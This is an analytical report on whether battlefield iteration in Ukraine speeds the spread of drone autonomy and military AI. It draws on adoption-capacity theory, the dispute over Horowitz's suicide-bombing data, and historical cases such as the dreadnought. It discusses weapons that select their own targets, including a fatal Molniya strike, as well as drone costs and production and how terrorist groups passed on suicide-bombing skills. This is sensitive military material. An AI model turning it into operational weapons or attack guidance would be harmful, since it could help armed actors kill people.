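# How combat feedback loops speed the spread of military AI

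## Drones, autonomy and diffusion: the basic ideas

Drones are aircraft that fly without a crew on board. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, small, cheap drones have become the main killing weapon of both armies, and a growing share of them carry software that does part of the pilot's work. Both sides improve them through a combat feedback loop, in which battlefield results lead to changes in a weapon or its software and soldiers then test the new version in combat. The iteration cycle is the time from a battlefield result to the changed weapon's return to use. In Ukraine it takes weeks rather than months or years, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian and Australian practitioners. Other states and armed groups watch this process, and some buy the weapons, copy them or train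 to use them. Diffusion is the spread of a capability, including the ability to use it well, from its first users to others.

### How cheap drones came to dominate the front

The typical weapon is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers through the drone's camera, often straight into the target. The online journal Just Security puts its price at $300 to $400 and says it partly makes up for Ukraine's shortage of artillery ammunition. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, by Molloy's count, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Other totals for 2025 are lower, partly because they count different things. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives at least 4 million drones made, up from 2.2 million in 2024 and 800,000 in 2023. Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Armed Forces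 obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, reported the defence minister's figure of 3 million delivered to the troops.

Ukraine's drone output in 2026 has exceeded the planned 7 million. In July President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was producing 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In late November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated this year's output of airborne FPVs at 8 to 9 million, excluding bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026), which reported his estimate, also cites Ukrainian intelligence that Russia planned to produce 7.3 million FPVs this year. Nearly all these figures come from people with a reason to impress donors or alarm allies, so the rise in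 output is more certain than the exact totals.

Estimates of drones' share of battlefield losses agree fairly well. Molloy attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to small drones. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, gives a similar share for Ukraine's drone units, which make up 20 per cent of its personnel. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPVs alone. Drones also appear to have changed tactics. Firsov reports that Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30–50 men to two, three or four.

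### A ladder of autonomy

A drone is autonomous to the extent that software performs its task without a person. Autonomy comes in steps, and a drone can have some without others. The steps below are ordered by how much of the attack software takes over from people, not by engineering difficulty. For example, software that keeps a drone on a target can be simpler than software that recognises a target.

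| Rung | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted flight | Keeps the aircraft stable | Steer, find the target, attack |
| Navigation without satellites | Works out position and corrects the route when jamming blocks GPS | Set the destination, find the target, attack |
| Automatic target recognition | Finds and classifies objects in sensor images | Decide which object to attack |
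| Terminal guidance | Keeps the drone on a target, even if the link is lost | Choose the target |
| Coordinated groups | Divides targets, timing or roles among several drones | Set the task and approve the attack |
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets once activated | Activate it, having set the area and the kinds of target |

People use "autonomous" for every level of autonomy. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military uses "autonomous systems" and "unmanned systems" interchangeably. A headline about autonomous drones may therefore be about drones with a pilot and a navigation aid.

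Piloted drones usually depend on a radio link, which makes them vulnerable to electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio links and satellite navigation. Electronic warfare can cut the pilot off in the last seconds before impact. One remedy that requires no AI is the fibre-optic drone, which carries its signals through a thin cable that it unreels in flight. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) dates this type of drone to 2024. The other remedy is to have software on the drone do part of the pilot's job.

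Drone navigation was automated early. *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), from KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, lists three substitutes for GPS: inertial systems, which estimate position from the drone's own movement; triangulation from the ground; and visual navigation, which matches what the camera sees to known terrain. Target recognition uses a model trained on thousands of images of, for example, military trucks. In *Знайшов*, a Radio Liberty report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI, Мартищенко quotes a soldier who says the software can spot a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it before the soldier has seen it.

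With terminal guidance, which soldiers often call "last mile" targeting, the pilot clicks on a target while the video still works, and the drone keeps flying at it after the video cuts out. The Kyiv Independent compares the software to the focus tracking in a digital camera. Interceptors work the same way against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Iran developed and Russia launches in large numbers. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* cites Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, as saying that the operator picks a moving target on a screen and gives the command, and the system then recognises and follows it alone.

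Software can make decisions on a single aircraft and also in the system that coordinates many aircraft. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* distinguishes these two kinds of autonomy and argues that definitions of autonomous weapons must cover both. In the small groups of drones now in combat, a person sets the target and the drones' software determines which of them attacks first and when.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

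On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the station. Onboard software then picked the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, according to the Ukrainian officers, investigators and drone experts whom Kramer (2026) interviewed for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The drone hit a wall instead.

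The evidence is fairly good. Investigators found no antennas on the drones used in these attacks, which rules out ordinary control by radio, and they read unencrypted code that listed the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer in recovered drones was its Jetson Orin, a consumer module that costs a few hundred dollars. But the account of the software rests on Ukrainian officials and the experts they worked with. People still made much of the decision, since they chose the site and the categories of target.

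The evidence for an earlier case is much weaker. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that Kyiv has not confirmed this, and that Ukraine officially fields no such systems and prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's description of the interceptors. After leaving office, Fedorov also told Kramer's newspaper that Ukraine had tested self-targeting AI.

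Some weapons already in service reach the top rung or come close to it. The Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can recognise a target, lock on and strike with or without a pilot, according to a Ukrainian brigade's description in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, describes the longer-range Hornet similarly in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Neither account establishes how often crews let the drone choose its target.

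In late 2026, the middle levels of autonomy are much more widely used than the highest. Both armies use last-mile guidance in several models of drone. Navigation aids and target recognition are common, and flight without a constant live link is no longer unusual. Drones also fight in small coordinated groups. In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues found limited teaming between people and machines rather than large swarms, with people keeping control of lethal decisions. Drones have selected targets without a person in tests and in at least one documented fatal strike, and a few models have this ability. *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026), a September report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, still concludes that AI cannot fully replace the operator.

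### Getting a weapon and learning to use it

Invention, acquisition and absorption are separate achievements, and different countries can manage each. Invention produces the first working version. Acquisition means getting a working example by purchase, gift, capture or copying. Absorption means using it at scale, with trained people, supply and doctrine. Iran developed the Shahed drone. Russia acquired it, then built the production capacity and developed the tactics to launch hundreds in a night.

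Counts of who has a weapon measure only acquisition. Molloy reports that three countries possessed armed drones in 2010, more than 40 by 2024 and 118 today, though the last jump is so steep that a looser definition probably explains part of it. Absorption is visible in how armed forces reorganise. Ukraine began the war with no formal specialism for drone operators. It has since created military occupations for particular types of drone, placed drone companies inside brigades and set up the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its armed forces. Few of the 118 countries have done anything comparable. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is meant to predict who will, by comparing the money and organisational change an innovation requires with what an actor can manage.

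What spreads is also not one thing. Four components can travel separately:

- **Hardware** is the airframe, motors, camera and onboard computer. Much of it is on open sale. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, yet Russian builders get it, and the company itself says that resellers offer it widely.
- **Software** includes the flight code and the trained recognition model. It copies at almost no cost, and a wreck can give it away, as the unencrypted module in Zaporizhzhia did.
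- **Data** are the combat recordings from which developers train and test such models. In June 2025 Britain announced that its firms would design drones using data sets from Ukraine's front line, as Janes, the defence publisher, reported.
- **Skill** covers flying, repair, tactics and the habit of changing a weapon quickly. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or from a practised user and can hardly pass on in writing.

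These components depend on one another. Such models need retraining for unfamiliar surroundings, as the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes, so a captured model may work on the day of capture but fail in a different season or against a new kind of vehicle. Without the data and skill to retrain it, the software becomes less useful to its captors as conditions change.

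Diffusion also takes two routes. In direct diffusion, people learn by training or working with those who already use the technology. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites reports that men linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion, its unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly drones. This remains an allegation, which Ukrainian counter-intelligence was investigating. In indirect diffusion, people copy from a distance. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, discussed by Zagorodnyuk, drew on lessons from Ukraine when it called for uncrewed systems "in high numbers". The British data agreement is more direct, so one country can use both routes.

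### Does fast iteration in combat bring autonomy to others sooner?

Many writers on the war assume that combat speeds the spread of military AI. On this view, combat speeds development, so onboard autonomy works earlier than it would have in peacetime, and others can then field it sooner.

The second link concerns the lag between the first user fielding a weapon and another actor fielding it. In its strong form, the link holds that this lag shrinks. Suppose a war leads the first user to field a weapon two years earlier. If the lag stays at three years, everyone else also gets the weapon two years earlier. If the lag grows from three years to six, they get it a year later than they would have without the war. The claim as a whole can still be true if the lag grows by less than the time gained.

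The first link has a plausible mechanism. Jamming breaks the connection between pilot and drone, which gives both armies a reason to want terminal guidance. Zagorodnyuk describes the front as a place of continuous military-technical experiment. However, civilian progress makes it harder to know how much credit combat deserves. The Jetson Orin came from consumer electronics, and machine vision was improving before the invasion and would have kept improving without it.

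Kempkey and colleagues judge that wars outside the great powers are likely to accelerate competition in military AI by demonstrating and spreading capabilities. They also acknowledge that non-state actors may gain access simply because AI improves and developers release models openly. They write that the transfer from conflict zones so far has been "human skill, not AI knowledge".

Rapid iteration may even slow the spread of a technology. A copy of last spring's drone can be useless against this autumn's jamming, and the faster the original changes, the more work the copier must do to keep up. Small Wars Journal makes a related point about the United States, whose rules and purchasing are based on the assumption that a weapon stays roughly the same throughout its service life. Such an army could buy a Ukrainian drone quickly and still lack any routine for changing it the following month.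 Fast iteration would then have sped up acquisition but made absorption harder.

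## Adoption-capacity theory and how it has been tested

Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that to use a new weapon well, an adopter needs both the money to buy or build it and the capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit.

The theory covers major military innovations, which are large changes in how leading armed forces fight. A new device does not count as one until someone has worked out how to fight with it. Other actors can respond from the "demonstration point", when a first user shows the world roughly what the innovation can do, as the United States did at Hiroshima. Adoption then often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few risk-takers go first, then most others, then the latecomers.

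### Money and organisational change

Financial intensity is the total resources an actor must raise to adopt an innovation. It depends mostly on the cost of each unit of hardware. It tends to be lower for innovations with civilian uses, because commercial customers already help pay for the factories and research.

Organisational capital is harder to measure. Horowitz treats it as a stockpile of assets for change, visible in an armed force's doctrine, education and training, and uses three indirect measures. The first is experimentation, the effort an organisation puts into trying new methods, roughly measured by research budgets. The second is critical task focus, or how narrowly an organisation defines its job. During the Vietnam War the US Army treated overwhelming firepower almost as the job itself, which made it slow to adopt counterinsurgency methods, whereas the US Marines define their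 task more broadly. The third is organisational age, which is the time since a change of regime or a defeat in a major war for a state's armed forces, and the time since formation for an armed group. Older organisations contain more people whose rank depends on established methods and who have the power to block new ones.

Horowitz judges how much organisational capital an innovation demands by looking at its first user. If that user was a young organisation without settled routines, he infers that older ones will struggle to adopt it. He also tries to measure capacity as it stood before the innovation appeared, because inferring capacity from successful adoption would make the argument circular. A reviewer in the *Yale Review of International Studies* doubts that he avoids this problem, since his definition of organisational capital is so loose. An organisation may also be old because it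 adapts well.

In his doctoral dissertation, Horowitz lists three alternatives to adopting a military innovation: countering it, forming alliances and moving towards neutrality. Most countries have preferred to counter the aircraft carrier with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to a review of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Armed groups have fewer choices because they cannot become neutral and their allies are usually too small to protect them, though allies can still teach them. Counts of drone owners therefore miss part of the response to drones, such as states' purchases of jammers and interceptors.

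### Who adopts, and how fast

An innovation's financial and organisational demands set the general speed at which it spreads. An actor's interests, threats, information and domestic politics help determine whether it tries to adopt the innovation. Its success depends on whether its money and organisational capital exceed those demands. Sorting innovations by the two demands gives four categories.

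| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | No case in the book. Almost anyone who wants it adopts, quickly, and the first user's lead is short | Suicide bombing. Young or flexible organisations adopt and established ones lag, so the first users keep a longer lead |
| High cost | Nuclear weapons. Rich states adopt first and many others rely on allies. Spread is slow but speeds up as costs fall | Aircraft carriers. Very few adopt, very slowly, and the rest counter or ally. The first user's lead lasts longest |

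Battleships, the book's remaining case, fall in the middle on both demands. The theory also predicts how innovations affect the balance of power. In a 2010 interview for *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Horowitz said that expensive innovations tend to help the rich get richer, while those that require a lot of reorganisation can badly disrupt established powers. The routines that made an army good at the previous kind of war make it harder to reorganise.

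Nuclear weapons cost an enormous amount to develop but demand little reorganisation. Even a crude bomb changes how other states behave, and a government can spread the investment over many years. The theory therefore predicts that rich states will acquire them first. It also predicts that the cost will fall as information spreads and more scientists gain experience, so that poorer states can afford them. Many countries that could have built a bomb instead accepted American protection and the obligations that came with it.

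North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the poorest economies in the world. The Yale reviewer takes this as evidence that a state that wants a weapon badly enough will find the money. South Korea abandoned its nuclear weapons programme once the United States extended its nuclear guarantee. Falling costs explain part of the North Korean case, but adoption-capacity theory has no measure of how much a government wants the weapon.

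Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs little but makes heavy demands on an organisation. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) uses an estimate of about $150 for the materials in one bomb. But a group must find people willing to die and persuade them to go through with it. It must also change its training, which traditionally taught members to evade capture and withstand interrogation. Each attack kills a member, so the group loses experience if it uses trained people. Hamas eventually recruited outsiders specifically for these missions, partly to spare its own members.

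The theory predicts that groups with long-established methods will be slow to adopt suicide bombing despite its low price. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA all failed to adopt it in the short and medium term. Hezbollah had only just formed when it began the first sustained suicide bombing campaign in 1982.

### A test on 233 armed groups

Horowitz could test this cell statistically because there are enough terrorist groups to compare. He began with 823 groups from a database covering 1968 to 2006 that the RAND Corporation helped build. He kept only those that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, to exclude groups that existed only on paper or for a single operation. That left 233 groups, of which 41 had used suicide bombing.

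He then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × age + other factors

Here p is the chance that a group adopts, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The coefficient b is the change in the logarithm of the odds for each extra year of organisational age, so a negative b means that older groups are less likely to adopt.

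The coefficient on a group's age was −0.066 with age alone in the model, −0.045 after Horowitz added the groups' motivations, and −0.048 after he also added geography and links to al-Qaeda. All three estimates are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Under the last estimate, each extra year of age lowers the odds of adoption by about 5 per cent, and ten extra years lower them by about 38 per cent.

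A fourth model, which let the effect of age differ for religiously motivated groups, showed a much sharper pattern. For those groups, each extra year cut the odds of adopting by about a tenth. Their modelled chance was 50 to 60 per cent in the first five years, 27 per cent by year fifteen and 15 per cent by year twenty-two. For other groups, the chance never exceeded 7.5 per cent in the first five years, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz attributes the contrast to religious networks, which carry practical knowledge across borders. His data cannot separate the effect of religion in general from that of Islam, since 69 of the 75 religious groups were Islamic.

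The results also counted against a rival explanation, the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing, because groups with nationalist or separatist aims were not significantly more likely to adopt it. Pape had studied only campaigns that used the tactic, whereas Horowitz also included groups that never did, such as ETA, which is the better design for explaining adoption.

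### Learning from a practised user

Al-Qaeda had money and commitment but still needed to learn how to carry out a large suicide attack. In the 1990s Osama bin Laden sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite the groups' theological divide. He reportedly told them to study the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. They brought back the methods that al-Qaeda used against two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

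Hezbollah and al-Qaeda became the two hubs from which suicide bombing spread. Hamas apparently learned it directly from Hezbollah, after Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon in 1992 and they began training with the group. Hamas also learned indirectly, when reports of the Tamil Tigers' suicide vest in Sri Lanka inspired similar devices. Nearly every group that adopted the tactic up to 2006 had a direct or indirect connection to an earlier user.

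The regression result is consistent with this. In the fourth model, with the other variables held constant, a strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied the odds of adoption by about six. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a plausible range from just over one to nearly thirty. Causation could also run the other way, since a group may decide to adopt and then look for a teacher. Horowitz answers that the search for a teacher shows there is tacit knowledge worth seeking. This is a fair reply about how skill spreads, but it leaves open how much contact makes groups want to adopt.

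Contact with Hezbollah was clearly not enough to make a group adopt suicide bombing. The CNAS interviewer named several groups that had dealt with Hezbollah but largely had not adopted the tactic, including the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine and Colombia's FARC. Horowitz agreed that such links make adoption more likely but do not guarantee it.

### The dispute over the evidence

In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli re-examined the study and concluded that it did not support the theory. They argued that groups turn to suicide bombing when their enemy's conventional forces are too strong for ordinary attacks. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli answered him point by point in *Authors' Response* (2015).

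Their most damaging objection concerns how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had disappeared long before. Two groups that each lasted a single year, one founded in 1983 and the other in 2005, therefore received ages of 23 and 1. In the percentages above, "year fifteen" describes groups that formed in 1991, and "the first five years" describes groups that formed in 2001 or later. The falling curve compares groups founded at different times, so it cannot show that a group becomes more rigid as it ages.

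The choice of 2006 also biases the result in favour of the theory. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks and the wars that followed may have produced groups that wanted to use suicide bombing from the start, however flexible they were. Horowitz controlled for groups that formed in Iraq from 2003, and age remained significant, but that control covers only one country.

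Horowitz replied that the theory's central prediction is that groups formed before the innovation's debut in 1981 should be less likely to adopt it than later ones. He also tried a different measure of age, controlled for each group's last year of activity and dropped groups that had ended before 1987. Gilli and Gilli welcomed these tests but said the problem remained. A group active from 1977 to 1987 saw very few suicide attacks, whereas one active from 1987 to 1997 saw the campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas. The later group had more to imitate, so a difference in adoption between the two could come from exposure rather than bureaucracy.

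Gilli and Gilli also objected that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in suicide bombing. A group that did not want to use it then looks the same in the data as one that could not. They measured incentive by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Once they included this measure, Horowitz's age variable was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level in seven of nine models.

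Horowitz answered that most suicide bombers attack fixed targets such as police stations, and that tanks have little to do with how well a state protects them. Gilli and Gilli conceded that their measure was imperfect but defended it as the best available, noting that 64.5 per cent of suicide attacks hit security targets and 12.2 per cent political ones, which are usually well guarded.

Their own case also has weak points. Armoured vehicles are an indirect measure of how hard a police station is to attack, and the data on them stop in 2001, before many of the adopters appeared. With only 41 adopters in the sample, the loss of statistical significance does not show that age had no effect.

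The two sides also disagreed about size. Gilli and Gilli preferred it to age as a sign of rigidity because the business research that inspired the theory often blames large, established firms for missing disruptive changes. They took the theory to predict that size would have a negative effect, but in their tests it had either no effect or a positive one. Horowitz objected that one of their size bands ran from 100 to 1,000 members. By Gilli and Gilli's account, though, his own results on size were much the same.

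On balance, the statistical evidence does not support the finding that older groups are less able to adopt suicide bombing. The case evidence for organisational resistance is stronger, though not conclusive. The Provisional IRA's documents listed "volunteer safety" among the criteria for a successful operation, which suicide bombing cannot meet. Other scholars think the IRA avoided the tactic because it feared losing public support over civilian deaths, and it may have had both motives. Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, suggest that the strength of collectivist culture in the surrounding society may also affect whether a group adopts the tactic.

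The evidence on contact with practised users held up best, and Gilli and Gilli credited Horowitz with a real contribution on that point. They disputed the suicide-bombing evidence but stressed that organisational obstacles can matter in other cases, and said they had shown in a separate article that such obstacles constrain the spread of drone warfare. The theory's two demands therefore remain useful for ranking drone capabilities, if a forecast also accounts for how much each actor wants those capabilities.

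### Whether AI gives the first user a lasting lead

AI is harder to place in the table because it is not a single weapon. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many other machines possible. He argues that how long the first user stays ahead depends largely on where the useful technology comes from.

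If military AI stays close to civilian AI, it should spread quickly. Companies have a commercial reason to copy one another, and many developers publish their tools. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less, and software is easier to copy than hardware. Leads in quality would then be short-lived, and armies would compete on numbers and tactics. For example, in 1940 Germany and its opponents in France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and the German army's advantage came from how it combined them.

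If the most valuable uses of AI are purely military, the first user could stay ahead for longer. Software that coordinates an entire battle, for example, has no obvious civilian equivalent. Military systems also need protection against jamming and deception, and some depend on classified information. If such uses matter most, Horowitz expects a few leading powers to pull away from the rest, though one of them could overtake the others by adapting its organisation faster.

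Developments since 2018 fit the first scenario better for the underlying models. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can extract the capabilities of publicly released frontier models without breaking into the Pentagon's systems. Onboard guidance has elements of both scenarios, because its computer and much of its vision technology are commercial, while the combat recordings and the experience of jamming are military and much harder to obtain.

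The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that AI's commercial origins will let all armed forces benefit equally. In *Engines of Power*, a direct reply to the scenario of rapid spread, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and finds uses almost everywhere, takes decades to change military power because it needs new skills, supporting inventions and reorganisation. Factories began to use electric dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity's full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their plants around it. Armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry should therefore benefit most.

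Their main example is Russia, which pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but lacked the electrical industry to use electricity across its forces as Britain did. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To check whether the gap merely reflected Russia's general backwardness, they also compared the two countries' adoption of submarines, a new weapon of the same period with far fewer uses, and found a different outcome.

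One technology is thin evidence for a law about all general-purpose technologies, but Ding and Dafoe's distinction between acquiring a technology and absorbing it is sound. They would not count a navy's purchase of one dynamo as diffusion. Horowitz's fast scenario mostly concerns acquisition, while theirs concerns absorption, so both can be right about the same army. Ding and Dafoe also note that Horowitz lists reasons why AI might not level the field.

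Ding later applied the idea to whole economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that power shifts towards the country that spreads a general technology through its economy fastest, and that where the technology was invented matters less. The reviewer for Asia Policy (2025) found this argument provocative but unsatisfying. Ding calls the ability to spread technology "diffusion capacity". According to a summary on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, he thinks China has much less of it than most commentary implies.

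For narrow uses of AI, imports can partly make up for the lack of a domestic industry, as Russia's use of the Jetson Orin shows. Ding's argument applies more strongly to an army that wants to use AI throughout its logistics, planning, training and weapons.

### Predictions for drones, guidance software and iteration systems

The theory ranks innovations by how fast they spread but gives no dates. The times below are rough estimates of how long an actor that wants the capability would take to get from a serious attempt to regular use.

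| | Money | Organisational change | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap FPV drones | Low for hundreds, over $1 billion a year for millions | Low for a small team, moderate for an army | Fast: months for a small group, one to three years for an army |
| Guidance software | Low to copy, moderate to train and update | Low while a pilot chooses the target, high once software does | Medium: one to three years for terminal guidance, longer for models that the user can retrain |
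| Full iteration system | Moderate to high | High | Slow: five to ten years in peacetime, perhaps three or four under attack |

Cheap drones come close to filling the empty cell in the theory's table. *How Far Behind is the US when it comes to Drone Warfare* (Plenzler, 2026), the notes to an interview with Horowitz, reports that one-way attack drones cost from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars. They should spread faster than suicide bombing did, because they avoid most of its organisational cost. Horowitz described suicide bombing as a way to substitute people for artillery and missiles. An FPV drone also delivers a small explosive precisely, but nobody on the attacker's side has to die. *One‑way attack drones* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) notes that groups aligned with Iran already use FPVs against American forces in the Middle East.

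A hundred FPV drones at $300 to $400 each cost $30,000 to $40,000, which many armed groups can afford. Four million cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, excluding pilots, repairs and training. Armed groups can therefore be early users, but only states and state-backed groups can use FPVs on Ukraine's scale. Adoption-capacity theory accounts for this difference poorly because it treats adoption as yes or no. The Yale reviewer objects that such a measure puts the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army in the same category because both have rifles.

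Terminal guidance is relatively easy for an army to adopt because it leaves the pilot's job in place and makes the pilot more likely to succeed, so few people inside the army have a reason to resist it. Horowitz similarly argued that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, threatened no high-status jobs. Software that chooses its own targets is harder to adopt because it would change who decides to kill, and with that, rules, training and careers.

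Technical limits also slow the later steps. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* describes a trade-off between running models on outside computers and running them on the drone. The most capable models will probably need outside computers, which leaves the drone dependent on a link that an enemy can jam. Smaller models run on board but can do less, and anyone who copies one still needs data and engineers to retrain it.

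A full iteration system, meaning everything an army needs to run its own combat feedback loop, should spread most slowly because hardly any of it can be bought as a finished product. An army has to let front-line units influence purchases, bring engineers close to users, retrain pilots constantly and promote people for skills that did not exist a few years earlier. Promotion alone takes years. Ukraine is also trying to make flying a drone as basic a skill as shooting a rifle, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. Ukraine's drone industry took several years to reach its present size, even under the pressure of an invasion.

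Horowitz judges an innovation's demands by its first user, and by that measure the demands are also high here. Much of Ukraine's drone sector is new, experiments constantly and has few old routines. Wealthy armies with long-standing procedures look very different. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) attributes the American gap in military AI to institutions, not technology, and a study by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, examines the barriers that slow adoption of autonomous drones.

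The evidence on organisational age is weak, so an organisation's youth alone is a poor guide to whether it will build such a system first. A serious threat and regular contact with Ukrainian or Russian practitioners are better signs. This prediction would be wrong if, by 2030, several armies with no recent war and little such contact were changing their drones every few weeks. It would also be wrong if armies that train closely with Ukraine and feel threatened by Russia had made no more progress than the rest.

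## How fast earlier military innovations spread

Earlier innovations offer a rough check on these predictions. The five main cases run from a battleship of 1906 to the armed drones of 2021. Russia's radio jamming of 1904 is a separate, shorter case. The relevant lags for the five main cases are the time until another actor acquired the innovation and the time until that actor absorbed it. For the aircraft carrier, absorption came about twenty years after acquisition.

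### The all-big-gun battleship, 1906

Around 1900 a typical battleship carried four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where the shells splashed, but struggled to tell the splashes of different calibres apart. HMS Dreadnought, which joined Britain's Royal Navy in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns and no intermediate ones. Its turbine engines let it sustain almost 21 knots, compared with 15 to 18 for older ships. Britain built the first such ship, but the idea was already public. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had publicised it in 1903, and British admirals knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies had plans for similar ships.

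Rivals followed Dreadnought quickly. Germany commissioned its first all-big-gun battleship in October 1909 and the United States in January 1910, each about three years later. By the end of 1914 about ten other navies had at least one. The main obstacle was money, because these ships were among the most expensive machines of the age, but navies also needed heavy industry and large enough docks. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which links the Baltic to the North Sea, and finished the work only in 1914. But admirals could keep their basic tactics. They still planned to form a line and outshoot the enemy's line, only from further away.

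Critics then and since have blamed Admiral Sir John Fisher, who drove the Dreadnought project, for wiping out Britain's own advantage in older battleships. Horowitz takes a similar view, according to a summary in Strategic Studies Quarterly. He argues that the leap helped newer naval powers such as Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because they had no large, outdated fleet to replace. Britain still kept its lead. Counting battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour, it had 29 dreadnoughts in 1914 to Germany's 17.

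Brazil bought dreadnoughts well before it could use them. It ordered them from a British yard with money from coffee and rubber, and became the third country to have one under construction, ahead of Germany, France, Russia and Japan. Its politicians wanted Brazil to be recognized as an international power. Two ships arrived in 1910, and that November their sailors seized them in a mutiny over flogging. When Brazil entered the First World War in 1917 and offered the ships to Britain, the British declined because they were in poor condition and lacked modern fire control.

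The war slowed the spread of these ships. Britain took over two that its yards were building for Chile, and another that Brazil had sold, unfinished, to the Ottoman Empire. Argentina received its pair in 1914 and 1915 because it had ordered them from the United States, which was then neutral.

### Russia's radio jamming, 1904

The first military to use an innovation can also fail to benefit from it. In 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese warships in the first combat use of electronic warfare. A year later, as the Russian fleet approached the Tsushima strait, Japanese scouts reported its position by radio. The Russian admiral reportedly refused a captain's request to jam the signals, and Japan destroyed most of his fleet.

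By 1914 Russia was far behind in radio, a field it had pioneered. At the Battle of Tannenberg its commanders radioed marching orders without encrypting them, and the Germans intercepted the orders and captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two Russian armies there had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. Ding and Dafoe point out that Russia had no leading electrical companies and bought components such as high-voltage transformers abroad until the war cut off imports.

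The Russian military had tried hard to make up for this by sponsoring research, training scientists and subsidising domestic firms, and in narrow fields it did well. Japan sent a delegation to learn from its school for naval mines in 1877, and in 1912 Russia launched the world's first submarine built to lay mines. Russia also went to war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some of them as good as any foreign boat. These weapons needed a small group of skilled people, whereas supplying a whole army with radios and telephones took thousands of electricians and the factories that employed them.

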